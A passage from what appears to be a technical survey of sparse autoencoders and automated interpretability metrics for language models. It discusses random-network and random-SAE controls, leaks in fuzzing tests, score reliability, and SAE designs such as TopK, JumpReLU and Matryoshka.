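In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. In some versions they also randomised the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the bottom of the model. They trained SAEs on every version, had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 latents from each SAE, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing, in which a judge checks whether marked tokens fit the explanation.

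The results for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions did worse when the models were small. In another control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different vector every time. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the test doesn't give everything a high score.

A random network can produce explainable latents because it treats a given token similarly each time. The token's vector enters the residual stream, and the random layers add to it without erasing it. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires whenever the token is, say, "Tuesday". The explanation "the word *Tuesday*" is short and accurate, so it deserves a high score. But the score doesn't show that the network learned anything in training.

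Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random models that the scores didn't reflect. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was usually smaller and didn't grow, which suggests that many of their latents respond to only one or a few tokens. But a wide spread isn't a good sign in itself, because the latents from the noise control had one too.

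The researchers offer two hypotheses about why SAEs work on random networks at all. One is that token vectors are already sums of a few features from a large set, and random layers preserve this structure. Suppose a vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of feature values, mostly zeros, and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by a table of random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

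which is a sum of the same few features along new directions. The other hypothesis is that random networks create such structure themselves. When the researchers passed pure noise through a small random network, an SAE could rebuild the outputs almost as economically as outputs that came from structured data. They found some support for both hypotheses and left open which one explains the results for Pythia.

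They don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. Karvonen and colleagues' board-game tests did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Those tests measure whether latents capture facts about the board, which a model has to work out from a list of moves, so latents that respond to single tokens probably don't help much.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which latents fire and how strongly, and a decoder, which stores one direction per latent and adds up the active ones to rebuild the network's activations. The researchers trained three kinds of control:

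- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns freely.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)
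- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random, and training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used the language model Gemma 2 2B and compared SAEs with 73,728 latents on several measures. To measure interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o mini explain 200 latents and then, for each one, try to tell 50 passages that fire it from 50 that don't. The probing test picks the latent that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies them. The editing test swaps some latent values to change one fact, such as the country the model associates with Paris, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same.

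The headline result compares fully trained SAEs with the best control for each measure, and the scores are close. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72. The table gives averages over three training runs, with 160 latents active per token. Explained variance measures reconstruction, from 0 for always guessing the average to 1 for a perfect copy.

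| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder's editing score is worse than it looks. It averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. One control on another model, Llama 3 8B, failed to reconstruct anything and still scored 0.485.

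The probing result is more damaging. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck, so a good probing score should be compared with the score of a random dictionary. Still, it is slightly too strong to say that random baselines perform as well as trained SAEs on these tests. Across the three model layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing.

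### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn. A direction that meets the limit exactly can be written as

$$0.8 \times \text{(random start)} + 0.6 \times \text{(any direction at right angles to it)}$$

so training can choose a component of length 0.6. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature would reach only about 0.1. A soft-frozen direction can reach about 0.6, which is far beyond luck.

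Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. That rules out an exact match between a latent and an arbitrary feature, but a partial match may be enough to score well on these tests.

The researchers' own results suggest that the learned component matters. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits that component to about 0.31, the explained variance was 0.69 and the editing score was 0.68. With the same kind of random start and no movement, these fell to 0.43 and 0.56. Allowing movement didn't improve the probing score, which is another reason to distrust that score. The researchers didn't include interpretability in this comparison.

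For interpretability, a simpler objection is that the test depends on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and both decoder controls train it without restriction. Only the frozen encoder makes the firing patterns random, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. So interpretability scores can distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones, at least on average. They are much weaker evidence about a hand-picked latent, because a random encoder also produces thousands of latents with readable explanations.

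### A test with known features

If researchers build the features into the data, they can check directly whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

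When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, so recovering them was possible. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three of the 3,200), although their explained variance was about 0.67.

In a more realistic version of the experiment, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well while missing most of the features.

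These features were independent of one another, unlike real features. But the same four designs ranked similarly on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test with correlated features, and TopK again recovered features best.

The implications for TopK on real models are less clear. Frozen versions of TopK were competitive with the fully trained one on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage comes from the artificial setup. That inference is shaky, because they also argue that the measures used on Gemma can't show whether an SAE has found the true features.

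### Answers hidden in the test passages

Even with a trained network and a good SAE, a judge may pass the test without using the explanation. Chen took the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen latents of GPT-2 small and looked for simple rules that pass them without the explanation.

The leak comes from how the software marks tokens. In a passage that fires the latent, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. Other passages have no activations to mark, so it marks random tokens. It marks as many as the average number of tokens with *any* activation in the firing passages, rounded up. That is usually more than the number that reach 30%. If a latent typically fires on three tokens in a passage but only two reach 30%, firing passages get two marks and the others get three, so anyone who knows this can answer by counting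 the marks.

Non-firing passages had 3.6 marks on average, and firing passages had 1.9. Answering "no" whenever a passage had the number of marks assigned to non-firing passages gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges.

The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen gives it that number. A version that uses only the unlabelled marks in a test still scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the judges. The comparison also uses reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia didn't store the originals. However, the public code reproduced the stored order of the passages in every test.

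The position of the marks also reveals whether a passage is a firing one. The software cuts most firing passages so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth of 17 tokens, and it nearly always marks that token. It almost never marks the ninth token in non-firing passages. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gives a score of 0.979.

These rules show that a judge could score well without the explanation. To test whether the judges did, Chen gave each non-firing passage a pattern of marks taken from a firing one. The two rules fell to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so Llama had apparently not relied on the marks. The other judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied on them, because it accepted firing passages 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token had no mark. But some of those passages may have been harder, and Chen couldn't repeat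 the test with Gemini because Google has retired the model.

Chen proposes that researchers report every score next to the best score of any rule that ignores the explanation. If $S$ is that best score, $e$ the real explanation and $\tilde e$ one that belongs to another latent, then a judge's score is evidence about the explanation only if

$$\text{score}(e) > S \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(\tilde e) \le S$$

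The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition, since 0.838 is below 0.969.

Tests with better passages can meet the standard. Chen cut 64-token windows at random positions and scored explanations on them by simulation. Always guessing the middle token gave a correlation of 0.003, down from 0.732 on the stored passages. With a commercial model called Jev as the judge, the real explanations scored 0.331 and shuffled ones 0.013. With Llama 3.1 8B, the real explanations scored 0.194 and shuffled ones 0.019. So the explanations contain information that judges can use, even though tests on the stored passages can't show it.

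Chen limits the conclusion to how high the scores are and doesn't claim that published rankings are wrong. Across 49 latents, Jev's scores on the stored passages correlated at 0.73 with its scores on the clean windows, so the two sets ranked latents fairly similarly. One published gap of 0.03 between a large and a small dictionary changed by only 0.004 when Chen corrected the marks. But the ranking test could easily have missed a problem. When Chen added a position cue to half of the latents, the test detected no problem in any of 200 trials.

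### Repeating the test

Repeating a test can show how much the result depends on chance and on arbitrary settings, but it won't reveal a leak that inflates every score equally. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) changed one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the explanations, or the wording of an explanation. It used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

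They measured reliability by comparing how much scores differ between latents with how much the same latent's score changes between runs:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between latents}}{\text{variance between latents} + \text{variance within latents}}$$

If the variance is 0.03 between latents and 0.01 within them, the reliability is 0.75. The researchers call that good and anything below 0.5 poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. Each cell gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus.

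| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Drawing new examples from the same texts changed the scores of individual latents so much that they were almost meaningless. For simulation and detection, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would, which is 0.4 latents on average when there are 250 to choose from. Choosing the "most interpretable" latents for closer study from a single run is therefore largely random.

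Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, although Paulo and colleagues had found that its scores came closest to human ratings.

Scores averaged over many latents varied much less. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. The researchers' main claim is that the settings affect scores more than the design of the SAE does. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. But these percentages describe scores for single latents. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so a comparison of two SAEs' average scores under identical settings can be more precise than one would expect from these percentages.

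The differences between designs were still small and inconsistent. The largest on Pythia was between the Matryoshka and standard designs, which differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but 0.01 on fuzzing. Van der Ben and colleagues used one judge, one layer per model and at most 267 latents per condition, and they don't claim the result holds for every setup.

### Explanations that change with the texts

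Changing the texts can legitimately change a latent's score, since a latent for computer code rarely activates on Wikipedia. But results also differed between the two general collections in the experiment, the Pile and C4. The ten latents that scored best on simulation with the Pile overlapped less with the ten best from C4 than random sets would.

The explanation can also change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, the neuron that had seemed to respond to song titles appeared, in Wikipedia text, to respond to historical events with dates. In novels, its strongest activations were on sentences about people taking things out of pockets and cases.

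The researchers trace this partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Texts from each collection occupy their own region, and neighbouring sentences tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction may therefore come from one neighbourhood and share a pattern. In line with this, two annotators both found a pattern in the ten most strongly activating sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

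The "neurons" here were coordinates of BERT's final output vector, which are more like dimensions of the residual stream than MLP neurons. There was little reason to expect them to do better than random directions, so the result doesn't contradict the rotation experiment in Network Dissection. But it shows that a clear pattern in the strongest examples from one collection is weak evidence that a direction is special. The researchers recommend testing every explanation on several collections.

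### Bad latents and bad explanations

A low score also doesn't show whether the latent or the explanation is bad. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to help people tell which. It shows passages that activate a latent at various strengths, explanations by three language models, and three scores for each explanation. Three experts used it for about two hours each on an SAE with 16,384 latents. Each labelled about 90 to 110 latents by hand, and a classifier extended their labels to the rest.

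The experts labeled 45–51% of latents "well-explained" and 43–46% "noisy", meaning that they could find no pattern in the passages. For only 5–9% of latents, the explanation missed a pattern that was there. A few latents had accurate explanations but made no sense as separate units. One fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent.

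If these proportions are right, better explanations would fix only a small share of the failures. But the proportions are uncertain because the classifier's labels were poor. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 latents, which one of the researchers labelled with help from a language model. The classifier scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on F1 averaged over the categories, while the experts scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The experts' labels alone support the same conclusion, since each expert found 16 to 25 noisy latents and only 5 to 9 missed patterns. Some "noisy" latents may have a consistent effect on the model's output, or represent something that people don't have a word for.

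Automatic scores were bad at finding noisy latents. A rule based only on scores and similar statistics identified 10% of those in the reference set and classified 58% as well explained. Individual experts' labels, including those that the classifier had extended, identified 67–87%. So a latent may score fairly high even when experts can't make sense of it.

### Controls for a credible score

Together, these studies suggest the following controls.

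| Control | How to run it | Result that supports the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Repeat the procedure on the same network with random weights | Lower scores, or clearly simpler latents |
| Random SAE | Train versions with a frozen encoder and a frozen decoder | The trained SAE wins on the same measure, over several training runs |
| Shuffled explanations | Give the judge another latent's explanation | The score drops to that of the best simple rule, or below |
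| Simple rules | Answer from the number and position of the marks alone | The judge does better |
| Clean passages | Cut passages at random points and give non-firing ones the same patterns of marks | Simple rules score at chance |
| Repeated draws | Test the same latents on several random sets of examples | Reliability of at least 0.5, and top latents that overlap at least twice as much as chance |
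| Several collections of texts | Test the explanation on texts it wasn't written from | It still predicts when the latent fires |
| Human check | Have people inspect a sample that includes high-scoring latents | They see the pattern that the explanation describes |

The thresholds for repeated draws come from van der Ben and colleagues, who also ask researchers to report which texts they used, how they chose the examples, how many draws they made and which model wrote the explanations.

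These checks require very different amounts of computation. Each control SAE took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Counting marks takes almost no computation, and shuffling explanations takes only another round of judging. Shuffling is the best first check because it directly tests whether the score depends on the explanation. A researcher who wants to recommend particular latents also needs repeated draws, and one who claims that a network *learned* its features needs to compare it with the random network.

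## Extracting features with sparse dictionaries

Most of the latents in these tests come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If the superposition hypothesis is right and only a few features are active at once, someone who knew the features' directions could work out which features are active on a given token. An SAE learns a set of candidate directions from the network's activations, without labels.

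### Rebuilding an activation from a few parts

Let $x$ be the network's activation vector on one token, taken for instance from the residual stream halfway up the model. The encoder turns $x$ into a longer list of latent activations, $f$. The decoder then turns $f$ into an approximate copy of the original vector, $\hat x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

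Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one latent and determines which inputs activate it. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's direction, $d_i$. The copy is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower a loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

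The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, which grows with the latents' total activation and so favours leaving most of them at zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours sparsity over accuracy. The penalty includes each direction's length, $\|d_i\|$, because otherwise training could halve the penalty without changing the copy, by halving every activation and doubling every direction's length.

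The three overlapping directions from the superposition example make a dictionary small enough to work through by hand. They are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), in a space of two neurons. Suppose the encoder's weights equal these directions, its biases are all −0.2, the decoder's bias is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.4. For the activation vector (2, 0.2), the calculation goes like this:

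1. The dot products with A, B and C are 2, −0.83 and −1.17.
2. Adding the biases gives 1.8, −1.03 and −1.37, and ReLU turns these into 1.8, 0 and 0.
3. The decoder multiplies A by 1.8, so the copy is (1.8, 0).
4. The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the loss is 0.80.

Other latent activations would give a more accurate copy but a higher loss:

| Activations of A, B, C | Copy | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
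|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.12, 1.23, 1 | (2, 0.2) | 0 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 2.12, 0.23, 0 | (2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1.8, 0, 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The first two rows both give a perfect copy, as do infinitely many other combinations, because adding the same amount to all three activations doesn't change the copy. These combinations all have the same reconstruction error, but the penalty is lowest for the one that uses only one latent. The penalty also has a side effect called shrinkage, which here lowers A's activation to 1.8 even though 2 would give a better copy.

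### Why sparsity is only a stand-in for explainability

Nothing in the loss measures whether a person could understand a latent. Researchers are betting that the features people would recognise are also sparse.

At the extremes, an SAE can reconstruct activations well without revealing any structure in them. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could reconstruct activations perfectly by giving every possible activation vector its own latent. Reconstruction is also trivial if the number of active latents is close to the number of dimensions.

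Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked for a single number to show where the explainable latents lie between these extremes. They first tried the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data. This generally didn't track how interpretable the latents seemed, and SAEs with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than sparser ones. (Ayonrinde and colleagues later had more success counting bits, but they compared dictionaries with equal reconstruction error.) Bricken and colleagues ended up relying on their own inspection of the latents, how many latents fired and how often, the reconstruction error, and tests on toy models with known features.

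### A model with one layer

Much of the later research on SAEs builds on *Towards Monosemanticity*, which itself built on earlier reports by other groups. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted the simplest language model that they couldn't already explain, and chose a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. In such a small model, a latent's effect on the output is nearly linear, so it is easy to check whether the effect fits what makes the latent fire.

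"Towards Monosemanticity" trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and mostly studied one with 4,096. It avoided more powerful methods of finding sparse sums, partly because they might recover features that the network cannot use. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as an MLP block, so the network could plausibly use any feature the encoder finds.

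One latent fires mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate it. Arabic's share rises from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at the strongest. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody would have found this feature by looking at single neurons. An SAE trained on a second transformer with different initial random weights contained a latent whose activations had a 0.91 correlation with the first latent's.

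The researchers had picked that latent because it was easy to check. To judge typical latents, one of them rated 162 latents and neurons on a 14-point rubric without knowing which were which. The rubric covered the rater's confidence in the explanation, how well it fitted the activations and the effect on the output, and how specific it was. The examples came from the whole activation range. The median score was 12 for the latents' activation intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

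This gap is large, but it rests on one rater's judgement of a very small model. The comparison also left out 168 dead latents, which never fired on 100 million examples, and 292 that fired less than once per million. Latents also did better in tests with a language model. Claude read explanations of latents and neurons, then guessed which tokens each one makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

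When the researchers replaced the MLP block's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the block provides. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, kept 94.5%.

### From thousands of latents to millions

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer, which takes less compute than using MLP activations because the stream has fewer dimensions. Many latents responded to the same idea in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the SAEs had been trained only on text.

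Soon afterwards, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Both groups called a latent dead if it didn't fire in 10 million tokens.

| Model | Latents | Dead | Approximate number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
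| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The GPT-4 dictionary had more live latents than the largest Claude dictionary, despite being half the size. Some of the "dead" latents may just be rare, since a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually be absent from the sample.

Both groups also found scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how an SAE improves with more computation. Templeton and colleagues found that the loss fell roughly as a power of the computation used, and that the best number of latents grew slightly faster than the best number of training steps. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error as

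$$0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the computation as a fraction of what GPT-4's own training took, and an error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation. Ten times as much computation removes only about 18% of the error above 0.09. The formula suggests that no amount of computation would remove the remaining 0.09, perhaps because some of the activity is noise or has a structure that SAEs can't represent.

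These laws describe the loss, and both groups were cautious about what it implies. Templeton and colleagues found that, with a sensible penalty, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that the loss was the best thing to optimise. Gao and colleagues reported that many randomly chosen activations of their GPT-4 latents still didn't have a single clear meaning.

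A dictionary can also get a good reconstruction score even when replacing the model's activations with its reconstructions seriously damages the model. The 16-million-latent dictionary scored 98.2% on the measure that gave 79% in the one-layer model, adapted to the residual stream. But when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. The score is so high because the measure compares using the SAE with setting the whole residual stream to zero, which ruins the model.

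### Open dictionaries since 2024

The very large dictionaries of 2024 were for closed models. Outside researchers mostly work with open collections, and one of the largest is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion weights. Most of the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and the collection also includes residual-stream dictionaries with a million latents at four depths in each model.

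The collection also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but take the input of an MLP block and predict its output. Their latents therefore describe what the block computes, which makes it easier to trace how latents in different layers affect one another.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for three Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. The collection has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, but covers only the first nine layers of the largest model. They describe another new collection, Qwen-Scope, as covering only the residual streams of the models before instruction training. Comparing the two could help researchers study what instruction training changes, although differences in the SAEs' training data would complicate this.

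### Changes to the basic design

The original SAE has several known faults, and most newer designs are each meant to fix one of them. These designs usually improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, but there is less evidence that they make latents more explainable.

The L1 penalty lowers activations that should stay high, which is called shrinkage. It also controls sparsity only indirectly, so researchers have to adjust $\lambda$ by trial and error to get the number of active latents they want. TopK solves both problems by keeping only the $k$ largest latent activations and setting the rest to zero. The loss then needs only the reconstruction error.

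To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues held the set of active latents fixed and searched for the activations that best reconstructed the input. These tended to be higher than the encoder's own activations in ReLU SAEs, but showed no such bias in TopK SAEs.

There is also some evidence that TopK makes latents more explainable. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues explained latents with short phrases that can contain gaps. These explanations had more than 1.5 times the recall for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with at most a 10% loss of precision. A likely reason is that TopK removes many weak, spurious activations. But these phrases capture only simple patterns, so the result may not extend to more abstract latents.

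TopK uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a word full of meaning, which Gao and colleagues say is probably suboptimal. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the average number of latents per token stays fixed while individual tokens can use more or fewer. This flexibility doesn't necessarily produce better features. In the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK recovered far fewer of the known features than TopK did.

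One latent in the largest dictionary trained on Claude fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming the latent after the bridge, because most of its activations are unrelated to the bridge.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Suppose a latent's input to JumpReLU is 2 on a relevant token and 0.25 on an irrelevant one. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the 2 and changes the 0.25 to 0. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.3 also changes the 0.25 to 0, but it lowers the 2 to 1.7.

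The penalty in a JumpReLU SAE counts active latents. This count doesn't change smoothly as the thresholds move, so training has to use an approximation to adjust them. McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU because earlier comparisons had found it slightly better at balancing sparsity and reconstruction. Gao and colleagues, however, had found TopK best in a comparison that included a close relative of JumpReLU. Neither result is about explainability, and McDougall and colleagues don't compare their latents' interpretability scores with those of other designs.

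JumpReLU also makes it easy to add a penalty for latents that fire too often. With a strong enough penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Since more frequent latents had slightly lower interpretability scores in their tests, the penalty might raise the average score. It might also break up frequent features that the network uses.

A latent that never fires, called a dead latent, wastes computation and does not help explain the network. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for dead latents and reset their encoder weights to match activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

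TopK needs a different remedy, an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a latent outside the top $k$ gets no training signal, so one that drops out may never return. Gao and colleagues combined the extra loss with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to its own direction. Without these measures, up to 90% of latents died in their experiments.

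Reviving dead latents improves reconstruction and provides more candidates to explain. But the reports of these methods don't include tests of whether revived latents are as explainable as the others, so having fewer dead latents isn't evidence of a more explainable dictionary.

A general latent can fail to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers, which researchers call absorption. Suppose a dictionary has latents for "city" and "Paris". The sparsity penalty is higher when both fire on "Paris" than when only one does, so training may build the city direction into the Paris latent and stop the city latent from firing there. Explaining the city latent as "cities" then leaves exceptions unexplained.

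Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, makes the first latents in the dictionary useful without the rest. It adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat x_{1:m}\|^2$$

Here $\hat x_{1:m}$ is the copy made from only the first $m$ latents, and $m$ takes several values, up to the full dictionary size. The smallest dictionary has no room for a Paris latent, so its city latent has to fire on Paris too.

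The Gemma Scope 2 team used a version of this method, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites earlier evidence that it reduces absorption. Less absorption should make general latents easier to describe accurately, but the scores are mixed. Van der Ben and colleagues found a clear difference from the standard design in simulation scores and almost none in fuzzing scores.

Improving SAE design may also matter less than it once did. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less excited about new SAE architectures than about using SAEs to trace computations and debug strange behaviour in models.

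### Size, sparsity and explainability

An SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately if it has more latents or if more of them are active on each token. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for both effects to their GPT-4 dictionaries. The table gives the reconstruction error the formula predicts, again as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average.

| Latents in the dictionary | 32 active per token | 128 active per token |
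|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Using 128 latents per token instead of 32 reduces the error more than making a million-latent dictionary 16 times larger. This adds almost no computation to training, but a person then has to read four times as many explanations to understand each token.

Whether individual latents become harder to explain when more of them are active depends on the test. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, explaining latents with lists of phrases worked best for dictionaries with many latents and few active ones. Having more active latents made these explanations worse. But it also made single latents better at detecting known properties of the text, such as its sentiment, and concentrated each latent's effects on fewer output tokens. Both benefits declined at 512 active latents, close to the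 768 dimensions of the model's residual stream.

By contrast, McDougall and colleagues scored explanations with a form of detection and found that larger dictionaries and more active latents improved reconstruction without significantly affecting the scores. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because phrase lists and detection miss different things.

Gao and colleagues also measured explanation and reconstruction together. They replaced every latent's real activation with the one its phrase list predicted, rebuilt the residual stream, and ran the rest of GPT-2 small on the result. They report that, in the best case, the model did better than one that predicts each token from only the previous token. Most of what the SAE had reconstructed was still unexplained. Larger dictionaries with fewer active latents did best on this test too.

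Adding latents to a dictionary doesn't always improve reconstruction. In the Qwen3 collection, He and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the outputs of attention layers preserved the model's predictions less reliably with 65,000 latents than with 16,000. They suspect that the larger dictionaries had broken stable features into less consistent pieces. They also found that increasing the active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed the share of variance explained but generally helped the model's predictions, so the two measures of reconstruction can give different results.

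A newer method appears to improve explainability while making reconstruction worse. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, don't train on a single layer. For each token, they pick the layer whose activation matters most to the model's next prediction, and they train one TopK SAE on this mixture. They compared it with an ordinary TopK SAE on a Llama model with about a billion weights, using 64 active latents per token and dictionaries of 16,384 latents:

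| Measure | Ordinary TopK | ScopeSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o's interpretability rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.15 | 4.44 |
| Latents counted as interpretable | 2,916 | 5,319 |

The last row counts a latent as "interpretable" if it fires strongly enough in at least four contexts, whether or not anyone can explain it, so it is weaker evidence of explainability than it appears. The rating is more relevant, but it covers only 100 latents per method. For each one, GPT-4o judges how consistent the examples look, which doesn't test whether an explanation predicts when the latent fires on new text. The higher rating is therefore modest evidence for better latents, but it suggests that researchers who choose an SAE by reconstruction error alone could pick the less explainable one.

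## Training networks whose own neurons are easier to explain

An SAE leaves the network unchanged and describes its activity with a second set of features, always with some reconstruction error. Researchers can also build or train the network so that its own neurons are easier to explain. The rotation experiment in Network Dissection suggests that this is possible, because two networks with identical outputs had very different numbers of explainable units.

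This approach requires training a new network, which may be less capable than an ordinary one. Training may also make the neurons people examine easier to explain by moving the hard-to-explain part of the computation somewhere else.

### Competition between neurons

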